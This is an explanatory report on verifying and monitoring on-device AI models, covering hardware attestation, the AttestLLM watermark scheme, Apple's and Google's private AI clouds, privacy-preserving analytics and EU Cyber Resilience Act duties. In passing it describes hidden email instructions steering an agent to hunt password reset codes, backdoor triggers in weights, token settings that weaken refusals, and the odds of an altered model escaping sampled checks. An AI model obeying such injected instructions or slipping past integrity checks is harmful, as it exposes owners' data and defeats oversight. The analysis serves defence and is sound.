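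This objection applies to AISeal. Its vault may protect a copied message from hackers, but the sender never agreed to the copy, and the messaging app can no longer delete it on schedule. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give apps a documented way to refuse AI access to their screens, files and notifications. Signal's own screenshot block is unreliable on Macs, and an agent might still reach messages through stored files. The block also stops users from taking screenshots unless they turn it off, and turning it off exposes their contacts' messages as well as their own.

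## What a device can prove about its model

A protected virtual machine can keep an attacker away from a model, but nobody outside the device can see whether it is doing so. Attestation gives outsiders some evidence. It is a signed statement, rooted in the device's hardware, that identifies the software the device is running.

Suppose a hospital has tested one version of a local model that summarises patients' notes on tablets. Before its server sends notes to a tablet, the hospital wants proof that the tablet has that version, rather than an altered copy or an older version with a known fault.

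### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The proof takes five steps, and each depends on an assumption:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in a protected part of the tablet's chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The hospital has to assume that nobody has extracted the key.
2. When the tablet starts, each program checks the signature of the next one before running it, beginning with code that nobody can change after manufacture. This is verified boot, or Secure Boot in Apple's terms. It ensures that the tablet starts with approved software, but an attacker could still take over that software later through a flaw.
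3. The tablet computes hashes of its software, known as measurements. They can reveal a change only in the files they cover.
4. The hospital's server sends a random number, called a nonce, and the tablet signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements. Without the nonce, an attacker could save a good report, alter the tablet and send the old report again.
5. The server checks the signature and certificate and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. Someone has to keep this list correct and remove versions with known faults.

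A valid report can still come from the wrong tablet, because someone with an altered tablet could pass the nonce to an unaltered one and forward its reply. To prevent this, the attested software can create a new pair of keys and put the public one in the report. If the hospital encrypts the notes with that key, only the attested software can read them. Google does this between the servers of Private AI Compute, its service for running phones' AI requests in the cloud. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They audited the service for the security company NCC Group, at Google's request.

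The service also requires proof from the phone. Manufacturers build certificates into Android phones, and Google can revoke a certificate if its key leaks. Google's server sends the phone a nonce with a timestamp, and the phone returns it inside a newly signed certificate.

Careless verification can make the other steps useless. One of the audit's findings is titled "Fragile and Possibly Insecure Verification of Android Client Attested Keys". The auditors also noticed that when no attestation had succeeded, a function in Google's open-source library had nothing left to check and reported success. They didn't expect this to happen in normal use, but suggested that the function report a failure instead.

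The hospital therefore has to trust the chip's maker, the company that signs the operating system, and whoever writes the verifier and its list. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind trusted execution environments are acceptable for monitoring AI systems.

### Adding the model to the report

Verified boot checks the operating system, but Gemini Nano and Phi Silica reach devices as separate downloads. Two phones could send identical, accurate reports about Android and still have different models. To cover the model, software that verified boot has already checked must hash the weights when it loads them and add the hash to the report.

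A device needs to measure the adapter, the standing instructions, the filter's block list and the settings for picking tokens as well as the weights, because all of these affect the answers. Chen and colleagues found in tests that changing the token settings alone can weaken a model's refusals. A report that covered only the weights wouldn't reveal that change.

Servers can have similar gaps. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* describes CVE-2026-20685, a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run Apple's larger models. The flaw let an attacker write files with full privileges while a server was starting, and Apple has fixed it. According to SoftwareSeni, attestation showed which software was installed but didn't cover the configuration files that the software wrote. This explanation comes from a company blog, not from Apple.

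A hash also means little until someone has examined the file it identifies. For ordinary software, that involves reading the source code and rebuilding the program to see whether the hash matches. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that this works only if every build from the same code produces an identical file, which Apple couldn't yet fully achieve for its private cloud. Google had published no source code for its own.

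Nobody can read a model's weights as they would read source code, so examining a model mainly means testing its behaviour. If the hospital found a serious error in 1% of the summaries it tested, and the hash of the model on this tablet matches that of the tested model, the hospital can expect a similar rate on the tablet, provided the settings, hardware and kind of notes are also similar.

### Five claims about an answer

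Suppose the tablet now shows a doctor a summary. "The tablet has been verified" could mean any of five things:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Support on phones and computers |
|---|---|---|
| The system is genuine | A signed report on the device's software | Available, and Private AI Compute requires it from Android phones |
| The model file is the approved one | A report that also covers the weights, adapter and settings | Depends on whether the platform measures the model |
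| This file produced this answer | A signed record that links the file, the prompt and the answer | Needs a model that runs entirely in a protected environment |
| The filter ran | Attested software that releases no answer until the filter has checked it | Needs the filter and the release of the answer in the same protected design |
| The answer is safe | An assessment of the answer itself | Beyond the reach of attestation |

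A device can prove that its system is genuine without proving which model it runs. Anderson and colleagues write that Google's server checks the phone's state and the app's integrity, among other things, but they don't mention the version of Gemini Nano. In September 2026 Google released software libraries that let banking and health apps check the security of a phone's components one by one. Android Developers Blog's *Introducing the AndroidX Security State Libraries* (2026) presents them as a more precise replacement for a single patch date. An app can use them to see whether a fix is pending, but confirming that a component is up to date isn't the same as having a signed hash of the model's weights.

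The hospital can't rely on the version numbers in Windows' update history or on Chrome's internal page either, because ordinary software displays them, and an attacker who controlled that software could make it show any number. Attestation is available through Android's key attestation, Apple's App Attest and, on Windows PCs, a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module. Before relying on any of these to identify a system model, the hospital would need to check that the platform's current documentation lists the model among the items measured.

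On Apple devices, the system version is indirect evidence of which model is installed, because the model changes only with the operating system. A tablet that proves it is running version 26.4 should have the February 2026 model, if its files are intact. On Android and Windows, the system version doesn't identify the model, because the model can change while the version stays the same.

### Proving where an answer came from

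Protected software could prove that the approved file produced the summary by loading the weights, running the model and signing a record that contains the hospital's nonce and hashes of the file, the notes and the summary. The whole calculation has to be protected. If part of it runs on an AI chip that the attacker controls, the attacker can change the results and the protected software will sign the wrong summary. Google's AISeal vault doesn't run models yet, so it can't provide such a record.

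The hospital could instead repeat the calculation on its own copy of the model. It would need the same notes, settings and random choices. Even then, a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token can lead to a different summary.

In September 2026 Apple announced a similar kind of proof for photographs. Reference Image is an optional camera mode that shows a picture came from an iPhone's sensor during a particular period. A photograph of a staged accident would pass, because the scene was in front of the camera. A signed summary would have the same limit, since it could come from the right model and still leave out the patient's allergy.

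To prove that a filter ran, the protected software must sign an answer only after the filter has approved it, and the recipient must reject unsigned answers. Otherwise, an app could skip the filter or change the text afterwards. The record should also identify the filter's settings, because a filter with an empty block list would run without blocking anything.

Private AI Compute comes closer to this on its servers. The model's response goes through separate servers, called AI Safety Modules, before it returns to the phone, and these servers have to attest to their software. The phone relies on Google's internal systems to check that attestation.

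### AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that checks a language model while it runs. The system is meant for device makers worried that resellers will replace the model they installed. Such a model doesn't fit in TrustZone, which typically offers 10 to 32 MB of secure memory, so the system runs it in ordinary Android and brings a few of its layers at a time into a protected virtual machine.

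Before the device ships, the maker hides a secret pattern of bits in the model, specific to that device. The pattern averages 20 bits per layer, with fewer in layers where changes are more likely to harm the answers. Training adjusts each layer so that, for certain secret inputs, multiplying its output by a secret matrix gives the right bits. For layer *i*, it tries to minimise:

|*W*(*M*′(*a*)) − *B*| + α‖*M*′ − *M*‖²

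Here *a* is the secret input to the layer, *M* the original layer, *M*′ the marked one, *W* the secret matrix and *B* the required bits. The first term makes the bits match, the second keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and α sets the balance between them. The team repeats the process after quantisation, because rounding damages some of the marks.

When the model has generated 100 tokens, the protected machine checks the bits of two to six randomly chosen layers, with the number depending on the model. If any bit is wrong, the machine stops the model and resets the device. The maker stores the secret inputs for each layer separately, so the machine can check one layer without running the rest.

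The team tested Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Phi-4 with 15 billion, each at 4-bit and 8-bit precision. Every marked model passed and every unmarked one failed. The unmarked models still matched between 55% and 81% of the bits, so a model must match all of them to pass.

| Average effect | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy on four language tests | 0.09% | 0.15% |
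| Extra time per token with AttestLLM | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Extra energy per token with AttestLLM | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Extra time per token with the whole model in secure memory | 472.8% | 626.3% |

The method in the last row has such a long delay because it loads the model into secure memory piece by piece. The team took all the measurements on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 GB of memory, running Android 13.

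Checking only a few layers saves time but can miss a small change. If an attacker alters *t* of a model's *L* layers and each check examines *k*, the chance of escaping *r* checks is:

(C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*))^*r*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 4 altered layers out of 36 and 4 layers in each check, the attacker has a 61% chance of escaping one check and a 0.7% chance of escaping ten. But ten checks take 1,000 tokens, and a 100-token summary gets only one, so most summaries from the altered model would reach the doctor before the device detected the change. An attacker who altered a single layer would escape all ten checks 31% of the time.

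The system also relies on Android to report changes to the memory that holds the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker hasn't taken over the operating system, although protected virtual machines are supposed to withstand an attacker who has.

### Why a maker's mark doesn't show safety

Zhang and colleagues want to protect the device maker's property by ensuring that only authorised models use its hardware. They mention that a replacement model might behave unsafely, but the watermark shows that a model is the maker's, not that it is safe. If the maker watermarks a model that already has a backdoor, the model will pass every check. If an owner replaces it with a safer open model, the device won't run the replacement.

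In keeping with the same aim, the team measured the marked models' fluency and general accuracy but not whether they still refused harmful requests. Kadadekar found that compressed models can refuse such requests far less often even when their general quality changes little, so a maker that changed the weights to add a mark would need to test refusals again.

AttestLLM's result also stays on the device, where it determines whether the model may continue running. To satisfy the hospital, the protected machine would also have to send a signed report containing a nonce.

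### What pKVM's certificate covers

In August 2025, pKVM, the hypervisor that isolates protected virtual machines on Android, received Level 5 certification under SESIP, a security standard for connected devices. Kovacs explains in *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance* that the standard's five levels range from self-assessment by companies at Level 1 to a rigorous evaluation at Levels 4 and 5.

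The laboratory Dekra carried out the evaluation under a scheme run by the certification body TrustCB. Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. According to Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level*, products that meet this grade can resist skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge and access.

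Dekra's certificate is good evidence that Android can't easily break into a protected machine, and Google also presents it as a basis for running AI on very personal data. But the certificate is for the hypervisor, which treats a model like any other data in memory. Dekra could establish that a protected machine's isolation is strong without knowing which model, if any, would later run inside, and that isolation wouldn't stop a model from giving wrong doses.

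The certificate also doesn't show what a particular phone is running. For that, the phone has to attest to its own hypervisor. Google says it will require Android manufacturers to use equally strong isolation for various security functions, but it gives no date.

### Two clouds that a phone can check

Some of the most developed attestation for AI protects data that leaves the device. When an iPhone's local model can't handle a request, Apple Intelligence can send it to Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the iPhone first obtains the certificates and attested measurements of a few servers. The phone compares the measurements with a public log of software releases and encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match can read it. Apple protects the servers' model files in the same way as their code.

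Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. In the version that Anderson and colleagues audited, the phone relied on Google to check the server's attestation and didn't compare the server's software with a public list. The phone's software contains a fixed public key for the service, and Google keeps the matching private key in a separate system. That system decrypts a request only for a server with a valid authorisation token, which another internal system, Borg Prime, issues after checking the server's attestation.

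The auditors concluded that the design gives strong protection against a rogue employee. User data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by making Borg Prime authorise a server that copies requests. Google's *Private AI Compute* promises that features can use the cloud with the same privacy assurance they have on the device, but that promise holds only for people who trust Google as a company.

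Apple's users need to trust a company too. Anderson and colleagues argue that whoever builds the hardware can always add a way to extract data, and this applies equally to Apple's chips. The public log makes one kind of abuse harder to hide, because an iPhone will send data only to software that Apple has listed. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software, so an iPhone can use a release that no independent researcher has yet seen.

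In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the proof there depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components an attacker could use to steal data. Someone who stole only one vendor's signing key therefore couldn't forge the proof. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

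Google is also changing its service. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) announced a memory that persists on the servers so that assistants can continue across devices (Pogorelec, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, 2026). The system that NCC Group audited in 2025 avoided storing user data on any physical medium, so the audit's conclusions can't be assumed to apply to a service with persistent memory.

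### Public inspection of local models

Apple and Google let outsiders inspect their clouds to different degrees. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple invites anyone to study a virtual version of a server on a Mac. Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers, and Apple reproduced the firm's report in *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). At launch, Google described its outside audit as a first step and left deeper checks for later.

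| | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute in November 2025 | Models on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record of versions | Log with measurements of all code | Ledger with hashes of server programs | Version labels for system models, and signed file lists for some open weights |
| Files to examine | Every production release | Wider access planned | Any files that researchers can extract, and open weights in full |
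| A way to run tests | Virtual server on a Mac | Rewards planned for researchers who find flaws | The device itself, often with the filters on |
| Outside audit | Ernst & Young, on setting up servers | NCC Group, on the design and selected parts | Dekra's evaluation covers pKVM, not a model |

Local models are easier to inspect in one respect, because researchers have physical access to the device. Agyemang and colleagues could copy Apple's model files and change them, which nobody outside Google can do with the models behind Private AI Compute. Apple treats the device as the standard its cloud has to meet, partly because researchers can inspect the device's hardware and software.

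A researcher who extracts a model also needs to know whether it is the official one. A label such as "Nano 4" doesn't identify the exact file. Google has opened the programs behind Android and Private Compute Core to public inspection, but its statement in the NCC Group report doesn't mention Gemini Nano. A vendor could let researchers check this without revealing the weights by publishing a hash for every version and chip, along with test results and a notice when it withdraws a version.

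Owners would also need a second device to check the first, because an attacker who controlled a phone could make its screen show that everything was in order. A laptop could send the nonce, verify the signed report and compare the model's hash with the public list.

Such reports could make people easier to track, since a certificate or a rare model version can identify a phone. Private AI Compute already has a way to reduce this risk. The phone creates a token and disguises it mathematically, and Google signs the disguised token after checking that the phone is genuine. The phone then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token that Google has never seen. The same method could confirm that a phone has an approved model without revealing which phone it is. The auditors warned that the timing of requests might still identify some users of Private AI Compute, though they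 considered this hard to exploit.

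## Monitoring without collecting users' content

A vendor can tell from a signed report which model a phone is running, but not how well that model works for the phone's owner. Without a central log of requests, the vendor needs other ways to find out what goes wrong.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) gives examples of problems that Google's developers want to know about but that would not make the software crash. A model may translate one region's new slang poorly, or people may ignore suggested replies that are correct but socially awkward.

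### What a vendor can learn

| Source | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and response times | A model that runs out of memory on one type of phone | Fluent but wrong answers |
| Installed versions | Phones that never received a repair | A repair that doesn't work |
| Counts of blocked requests | A filter that suddenly blocks twice as much | Whether the blocked requests were harmful |
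| Voluntary reports | A particular bad answer, with its context | Anything users don't notice or don't report |
| Tests on the vendor's own devices | Faults in the cases it tests | Uses it didn't think of |

If the number of blocks doubles after an update, the filter may have become stricter, the model may be writing worse text, or users may be trying something new. The vendor can narrow down the cause by running the old and new versions on its own phones.

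Apple collects device analytics only from people who agree to share them. According to Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025), the data can include hardware details, performance statistics and how people use their apps, and users can read it on the device. In a privacy notice from September 2026, Apple adds that it may collect aggregate trends about the content Apple Intelligence processes. For requests that go to Private Cloud Compute, it may also record the approximate size, the feature used and the time taken. Users can turn on a report themselves, but it covers requests sent off the device, not what the local model wrote.

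Google's promise to keep AICore users' data on the phone covers only content. Google still receives metrics about performance and use, according to its *Terms & Privacy* for ML Kit. *Access to Experiment with Gemini Nano Program Additional Terms of Service* lists detecting misuse as one purpose of such metrics. They could reveal that an app calls the model unusually often, but not the content of its requests. The wording is broad enough to include counts of blocked requests, though Google doesn't mention them.

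Microsoft says it receives no prompts or answers while Phi Silica is running. Windows does send diagnostic data, which can show whether crashes are more common with a certain amount of memory or a certain driver, according to Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 26H1 required diagnostic data events and fields*. Most diagnostic events also include the Windows version and build, but these don't identify the version of Phi Silica, which Microsoft updates separately.

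Microsoft leaves much of the monitoring to app developers. It asks them to track how often the filter blocks something and to watch for changes after system updates. But it tells them not to log prompts or answers without informed consent, and it publishes no evaluation results for Phi Silica that they could use as a baseline. A developer with 500 users may also never see a failure that affects one person in 10,000.

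### Noise added on the phone

Suppose a vendor wants to know how many phones have given a scam warning that the owner marked as wrong. Each phone knows its own answer, yes or no, and the vendor wants the total without learning any individual answer. With a method called randomised response, the phone reports the truth with probability *q* and the opposite otherwise:

*q* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This gives local differential privacy, where "local" means that the phone adds the noise before sending anything. Any report is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy.

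With ε = 1, *q* is about 73% and the ratio is about 2.7. If 1 phone in 1,000 has had the problem, a phone that reports "yes" has only a 0.27% chance of having had it.

The vendor knows *q*, so it can correct the total. If *p* is the true share of affected phones and *r* the share that report "yes", then:

*r* = (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1), and therefore *p* = (*r* − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1)

If none of a million phones had the problem, about 268,900 would still report "yes" because of the random answers. If 1,000 phones (0.1%) had it, the vendor would expect 462 more "yes" reports, but the random answers alone typically shift the total by about 443. After the vendor corrects for the random answers, its estimate of the share of affected phones has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. That is as large as the share itself, so the estimate could easily come out as zero or 0.2%.

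The vendor would need about 8.3 million phones to make this harm three times as large as the standard error. It could also choose a larger ε and give each user less privacy:

| ε | Chance that a phone tells the truth | Standard error with a million phones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.20 points |
| 1 | 73% | 0.10 points |
| 2 | 88% | 0.04 points |
| 4 | 98% | 0.01 points |

Asking the same phone repeatedly also weakens the user's privacy, because the vendor can average out the noise. In the worst case, 30 answers, each with fresh noise at ε = 1, add up to ε = 30.

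To learn which Genmoji, or custom emoji, people request, Apple collects reports from randomly chosen phones whose owners share analytics. Each report indicates whether a particular prompt fragment has been used on the phone. Apple adds enough random noise to the reporting process that it can detect a term only if hundreds of people use it. This protects someone with an unusual request, but it would also hide a dangerous prompt that only 50 people had discovered.

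Emails are too long for this method. Apple instead writes synthetic emails and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of phones. Each phone compares the summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends a signal about which is closest. Apple learns only which synthetic emails are the closest match most often. It can then test its model on realistic emails without collecting real ones. This test set reflects common emails, so Apple would have to add rare and dangerous cases separately.

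### Noise added to the total

The vendor can get a much more accurate count by adding noise once, to the total. With ε = 1, a standard method typically shifts the count by about 1.4 phones, compared with about 960 in the example above. The 1,000 affected phones would be easy to detect in the total. But whoever adds up the true answers could also read each phone's answer, so the system has to prevent that.

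Secure aggregation does this with cryptography. In the version that Gascón and Raykova describe, the server adds up encrypted answers without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold the pieces needed to decrypt the total, which already has noise added. Each phone sends a single message, whereas Google's earlier methods required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. Google also runs the calculation in protected server hardware. Because the answers stay encrypted, an attacker who broke into that hardware still wouldn't find individual answers. Gascón and Raykova said in May 2026 that SafetyCore, which powers Android's nudity warnings, would use the system to measure how well its tools work.

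Confidential aggregation relies on the protected hardware alone. Google introduced it for its Gboard keyboard, as Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, explain, and later used it for Recorder, a Pixel app that transcribes and summarises speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe the steps:

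1. If the owner has turned on "Improve for everyone", the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them with a list of the processing steps it allows.
2. A key service in protected hardware releases the decryption keys only to software on that list. Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's code appears in a public log.
3. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, sorts each transcript into a topic, such as reminders or business meetings.
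4. The software counts the topics, adds noise with ε = 1 and gives Google only the totals.

The transcripts leave the phone, although Google can't read them if the protection works. In return, developers can ask new questions by changing Gemma's instructions. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest having a model grade Recorder's summaries. This could find fluent but wrong answers, which a phone can't report because it can't detect the errors. Their published result shows only topics.

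The grader would also make mistakes. Google's system handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch (Tandon, 2026), and if dangerous errors are rare among them, most of the flagged summaries could be false alarms, as with the filters described earlier. The vendor could still compare two versions of the model, provided the grader made similar mistakes on both.

It is also unclear how much privacy each person gets. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as "user-level", which should cover everything one person contributes. But *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) says the system treats each upload separately. If someone uploaded ten transcripts, the combined guarantee could be as weak as ε = 10. A vendor can avoid this by limiting how often each phone uploads, and the team planned to let the server group a user's uploads. The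 paper also acknowledges that the length of encrypted data or the timing of the calculation could leak information.

### Warnings and records on the phone

Android's Live Threat Detection uses on-device AI to monitor how apps behave and warns the owner about suspicious ones. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced warnings about apps that forward text messages or cover the screen with invisible content. On Android 17, Google also planned to watch for patterns such as an app hiding its icon and then launching from the background. Google can send phones new rules for detecting these patterns without a system update.

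A similar monitor could watch AI agents. It might warn the owner when an agent reads a stranger's email and then searches for password reset codes, without sending any of that text to Google. Google doesn't mention prompts, answers or agents' actions in its description of Live Threat Detection, so an app that misused a local model would apparently trigger a warning only if it also did something on Google's list.

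Intrusion Logging keeps evidence for people who suspect someone has hacked their phone. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data for consensual forensic analysis* (2026) explains that it was needed because investigators had relied on logs designed for other purposes, which often lacked context or had disappeared by the time they looked. Amnesty advised Google on the design.

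According to Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection*, an Android phone with this logging turned on records events such as app launches, installations, network connections and USB file transfers, then encrypts the records and uploads them to Google's servers. The encryption keys depend on the owner's Google password and screen lock, so Google can't read the log. Reporters Without Borders, quoted by The Hacker News, says that malware on the phone can't delete or alter the stored copy. The owner can download the log and give it to an expert.

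This protection also creates privacy risks for owners. Nobody can delete the logs for 12 months, even if the owner closes the account, and Google warns that the law may force owners to hand over decrypted logs. The logs can also reveal which websites someone visited in Chrome's Incognito mode. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Android 17 makes it harder for spyware to cover its tracks* reported that users still had to turn on logging separately within Android's Advanced Protection mode.

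Google's examples of logged events don't include prompts, answers or model versions. After the noodle recipe attack described earlier, the log might show that the email and shopping apps had started, but probably not the hidden instruction or the agent's second search. An AI log could follow the same design and record the model's version, the filter's decisions and the functions an agent called. Even without any text, this log would reveal a lot about the owner's life, so it should be optional too.

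### The dispute over scanning

The methods described so far either give the vendor totals or leave the evidence with the owner. In August 2021, Apple proposed a different approach, in which iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud.

A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a code that stayed the same after small edits. The phone would compare the code with a list of codes for images that child protection organisations had identified. Cryptography would hide the results from the owner, and from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then review those photos and report confirmed cases to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

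Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from iOS and produced two different images with the same code. Apple replied that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it argued that scanning private iCloud data would give data thieves new ways to attack and could lead to broader surveillance.

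The first argument for scanning is that victims suffer again each time someone shares the images. End-to-end encryption prevents a service from finding these images on its servers, but software on the phone can check for them without giving the company access to everything else. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that such scanning could be safe in many situations. As one safeguard, Apple planned to use only codes supplied by organisations in at least two countries.

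*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), by fourteen security researchers, argues against scanning photos on users' phones. Its main objection is that the software can search for anything on its list. A government could demand that codes for political images be added, and owners couldn't tell from the codes what their phones were searching for. Apple planned to search only photos bound for iCloud, but it could later change that policy. The researchers also doubted that scanning would catch determined offenders, who can study the software on their own phones and alter images until they no longer match.

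The two sides disagree mostly about whether the limits would survive political pressure. Attestation could prove which list a phone currently uses, but it could not establish who will choose future lists.

A local model that reported suspicious prompts to its vendor would raise the same objections, and it would probably flag more innocent people because it would have to classify new text, while Apple planned to look for copies of known images. In the earlier example of a filter with a 1% false alarm rate, only about 9% of the blocked requests were harmful.

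Lawmakers have since moved away from requiring such scanning everywhere. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to search for abuse material, including in encrypted messages. The European Parliament's 2023 position excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the EU's member states dropped mandatory scanning from their negotiating position, but wanted to let companies keep scanning voluntarily. In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator require accredited detection technology, though the government said that year that the regulator would do so only where technically feasible.

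### How a fault reaches the vendor

Users can report bad answers from Apple Intelligence to Apple. According to Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy*, the company receives whatever the user includes, along with the device model, the system version, the language and, in some cases, the AI model's version. Users can remove material before sending a report. Apple may use what they send to train its models and may keep a report linked to the user for up to a year.

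If a bad answer appears in another company's app, the user may complain to that app's developer instead of Apple. Apple gives developers a function that packages the session with the type of problem, an explanation and the answer they wanted. Apple staff say in a forum reply, *Foundation Models*, that they can hardly act without the session's transcript. But the transcript may contain a user's private text, so the developer has to ask permission or reproduce the fault with an invented example.

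Monitoring without collecting users' content can be difficult in the cases that matter most. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the developer of an app whose users often struggle with their mental health described using Apple's model to check whether someone seemed to be in deep distress, so that the app could show crisis support. The guardrails often blocked the answer, so the support didn't appear. Apple's engineer replied that the team was investigating. A simple count of blocked requests would have made these failures look like correct blocks.

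Microsoft advises developers to collect feedback inside their apps and to have a way to turn off Phi Silica quickly if they discover a safety problem. Turning it off in one app protects only that app's users, because other apps keep using the model until their developers or Microsoft act.

Publicity can be faster than any of these routes. In December 2024, BBC readers received Apple notification summaries falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained publicly, and in January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news apps through a system update.

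Public records cover only some failures of local models. The CVE list catalogs security flaws in software, so a bug in the code that runs a model can get an entry, but a false summary written by the model normally can't. The AI Incident Database collects harmful failures of AI systems, mostly from press reports, so a local model's mistakes are likely to appear there only if they make the news. Its entries don't have to include the model's version or whether it ran on the device, which makes it hard to count failures of local models or check whether an update fixed them. Some laws require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities (see the section on legal duties).

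## Legal duties to update and control on-device models

Suppose a phone maker licenses a small language model from an AI laboratory and sells phones containing it in the European Union. A software company then sells a letter-writing app that adds its own adapter to the model. If the model has a fault, the three companies' duties depend mainly on whose product contains the fault and whether an attacker can exploit it.

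### Who has to repair the fault

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's law on the security of hardware and software, puts the main duty on the manufacturer. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer is the company that develops a product, or has others develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The phone maker is therefore responsible for the whole phone, including the model it licensed. If the phone maker finds a vulnerability in a component, it must fix the vulnerability and tell the component's maker. The app developer has the same responsibility for the app and its adapter.

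It is less clear whether the laboratory has duties under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The Act covers software components that a company sells separately, but it defines software as computer code, and a weights file consists mostly of numbers. If the laboratory gives the model away as open-source software, the Act's recitals exclude it unless the laboratory makes money from it. Making money can include using the software to sell other services, or requiring users' personal data for purposes such as advertising. Even if the Act does not cover the laboratory, the phone maker still has to repair the phone.

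Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. A phone maker whose model licence includes new weights for only two years would need another way to protect users for the remaining three, such as adding a filter or withdrawing the feature.

Security updates must be free and, where appropriate, install automatically unless the user opts out. Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must also provide them separately from new features. This is easy for a block list but hard for model weights, because retraining can change any of the model's answers.

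These duties apply from 11 December 2027. They cover products placed on the market before then only if someone substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. So in December 2026, the CRA requires the phone maker to report certain faults but not yet to repair them. EU consumer law already requires sellers to make sure buyers get the updates they can reasonably expect.

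### Reporting an attack

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, even in older products. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines. Suppose the phone maker establishes at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that criminals are stealing data by sending messages that exploit the model:

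- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it must send an early warning.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must send a fuller notification with an initial assessment.
- If a repair becomes available on 22 March, it must send a final report by 5 April.

It also has to inform affected users. For a severe incident, such as an intruder taking over the update server, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

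Manufacturers file these reports on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to a national response team, which forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to file again.

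The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes "aware" of the problem. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that this means the manufacturer is reasonably certain of the problem after a prompt initial assessment. Without a central log of requests, the manufacturer of an on-device model may learn of an attack only when a customer or researcher reports it. It could therefore meet every deadline even if it first reports the attacks months after they began.

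The CRA has no special rule for adapters. The phone maker has to report a flaw in the base model, and the developer has to report one in the adapter. If a flaw appears only when the model and adapter are used together, each company has to find out whether the flaw is in its own product.

### Can a harmful answer be a vulnerability?

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't mention AI models, so the table shows a likely reading:

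| Fault | Vulnerability? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A malformed picture makes the runtime execute an attacker's code | Yes | This is an ordinary software flaw |
| Hidden text in an email makes an agent send password reset codes to a stranger | Probably | An outsider uses the model's weakness to get private data |
| A phrase in a message triggers a backdoor in the weights | Probably | An outsider can control the model |
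| The owner persuades the model to explain how to make a weapon | Probably not | The owner isn't attacking the phone |
| The model gets a medicine dose wrong in a summary | No | No attacker is involved |

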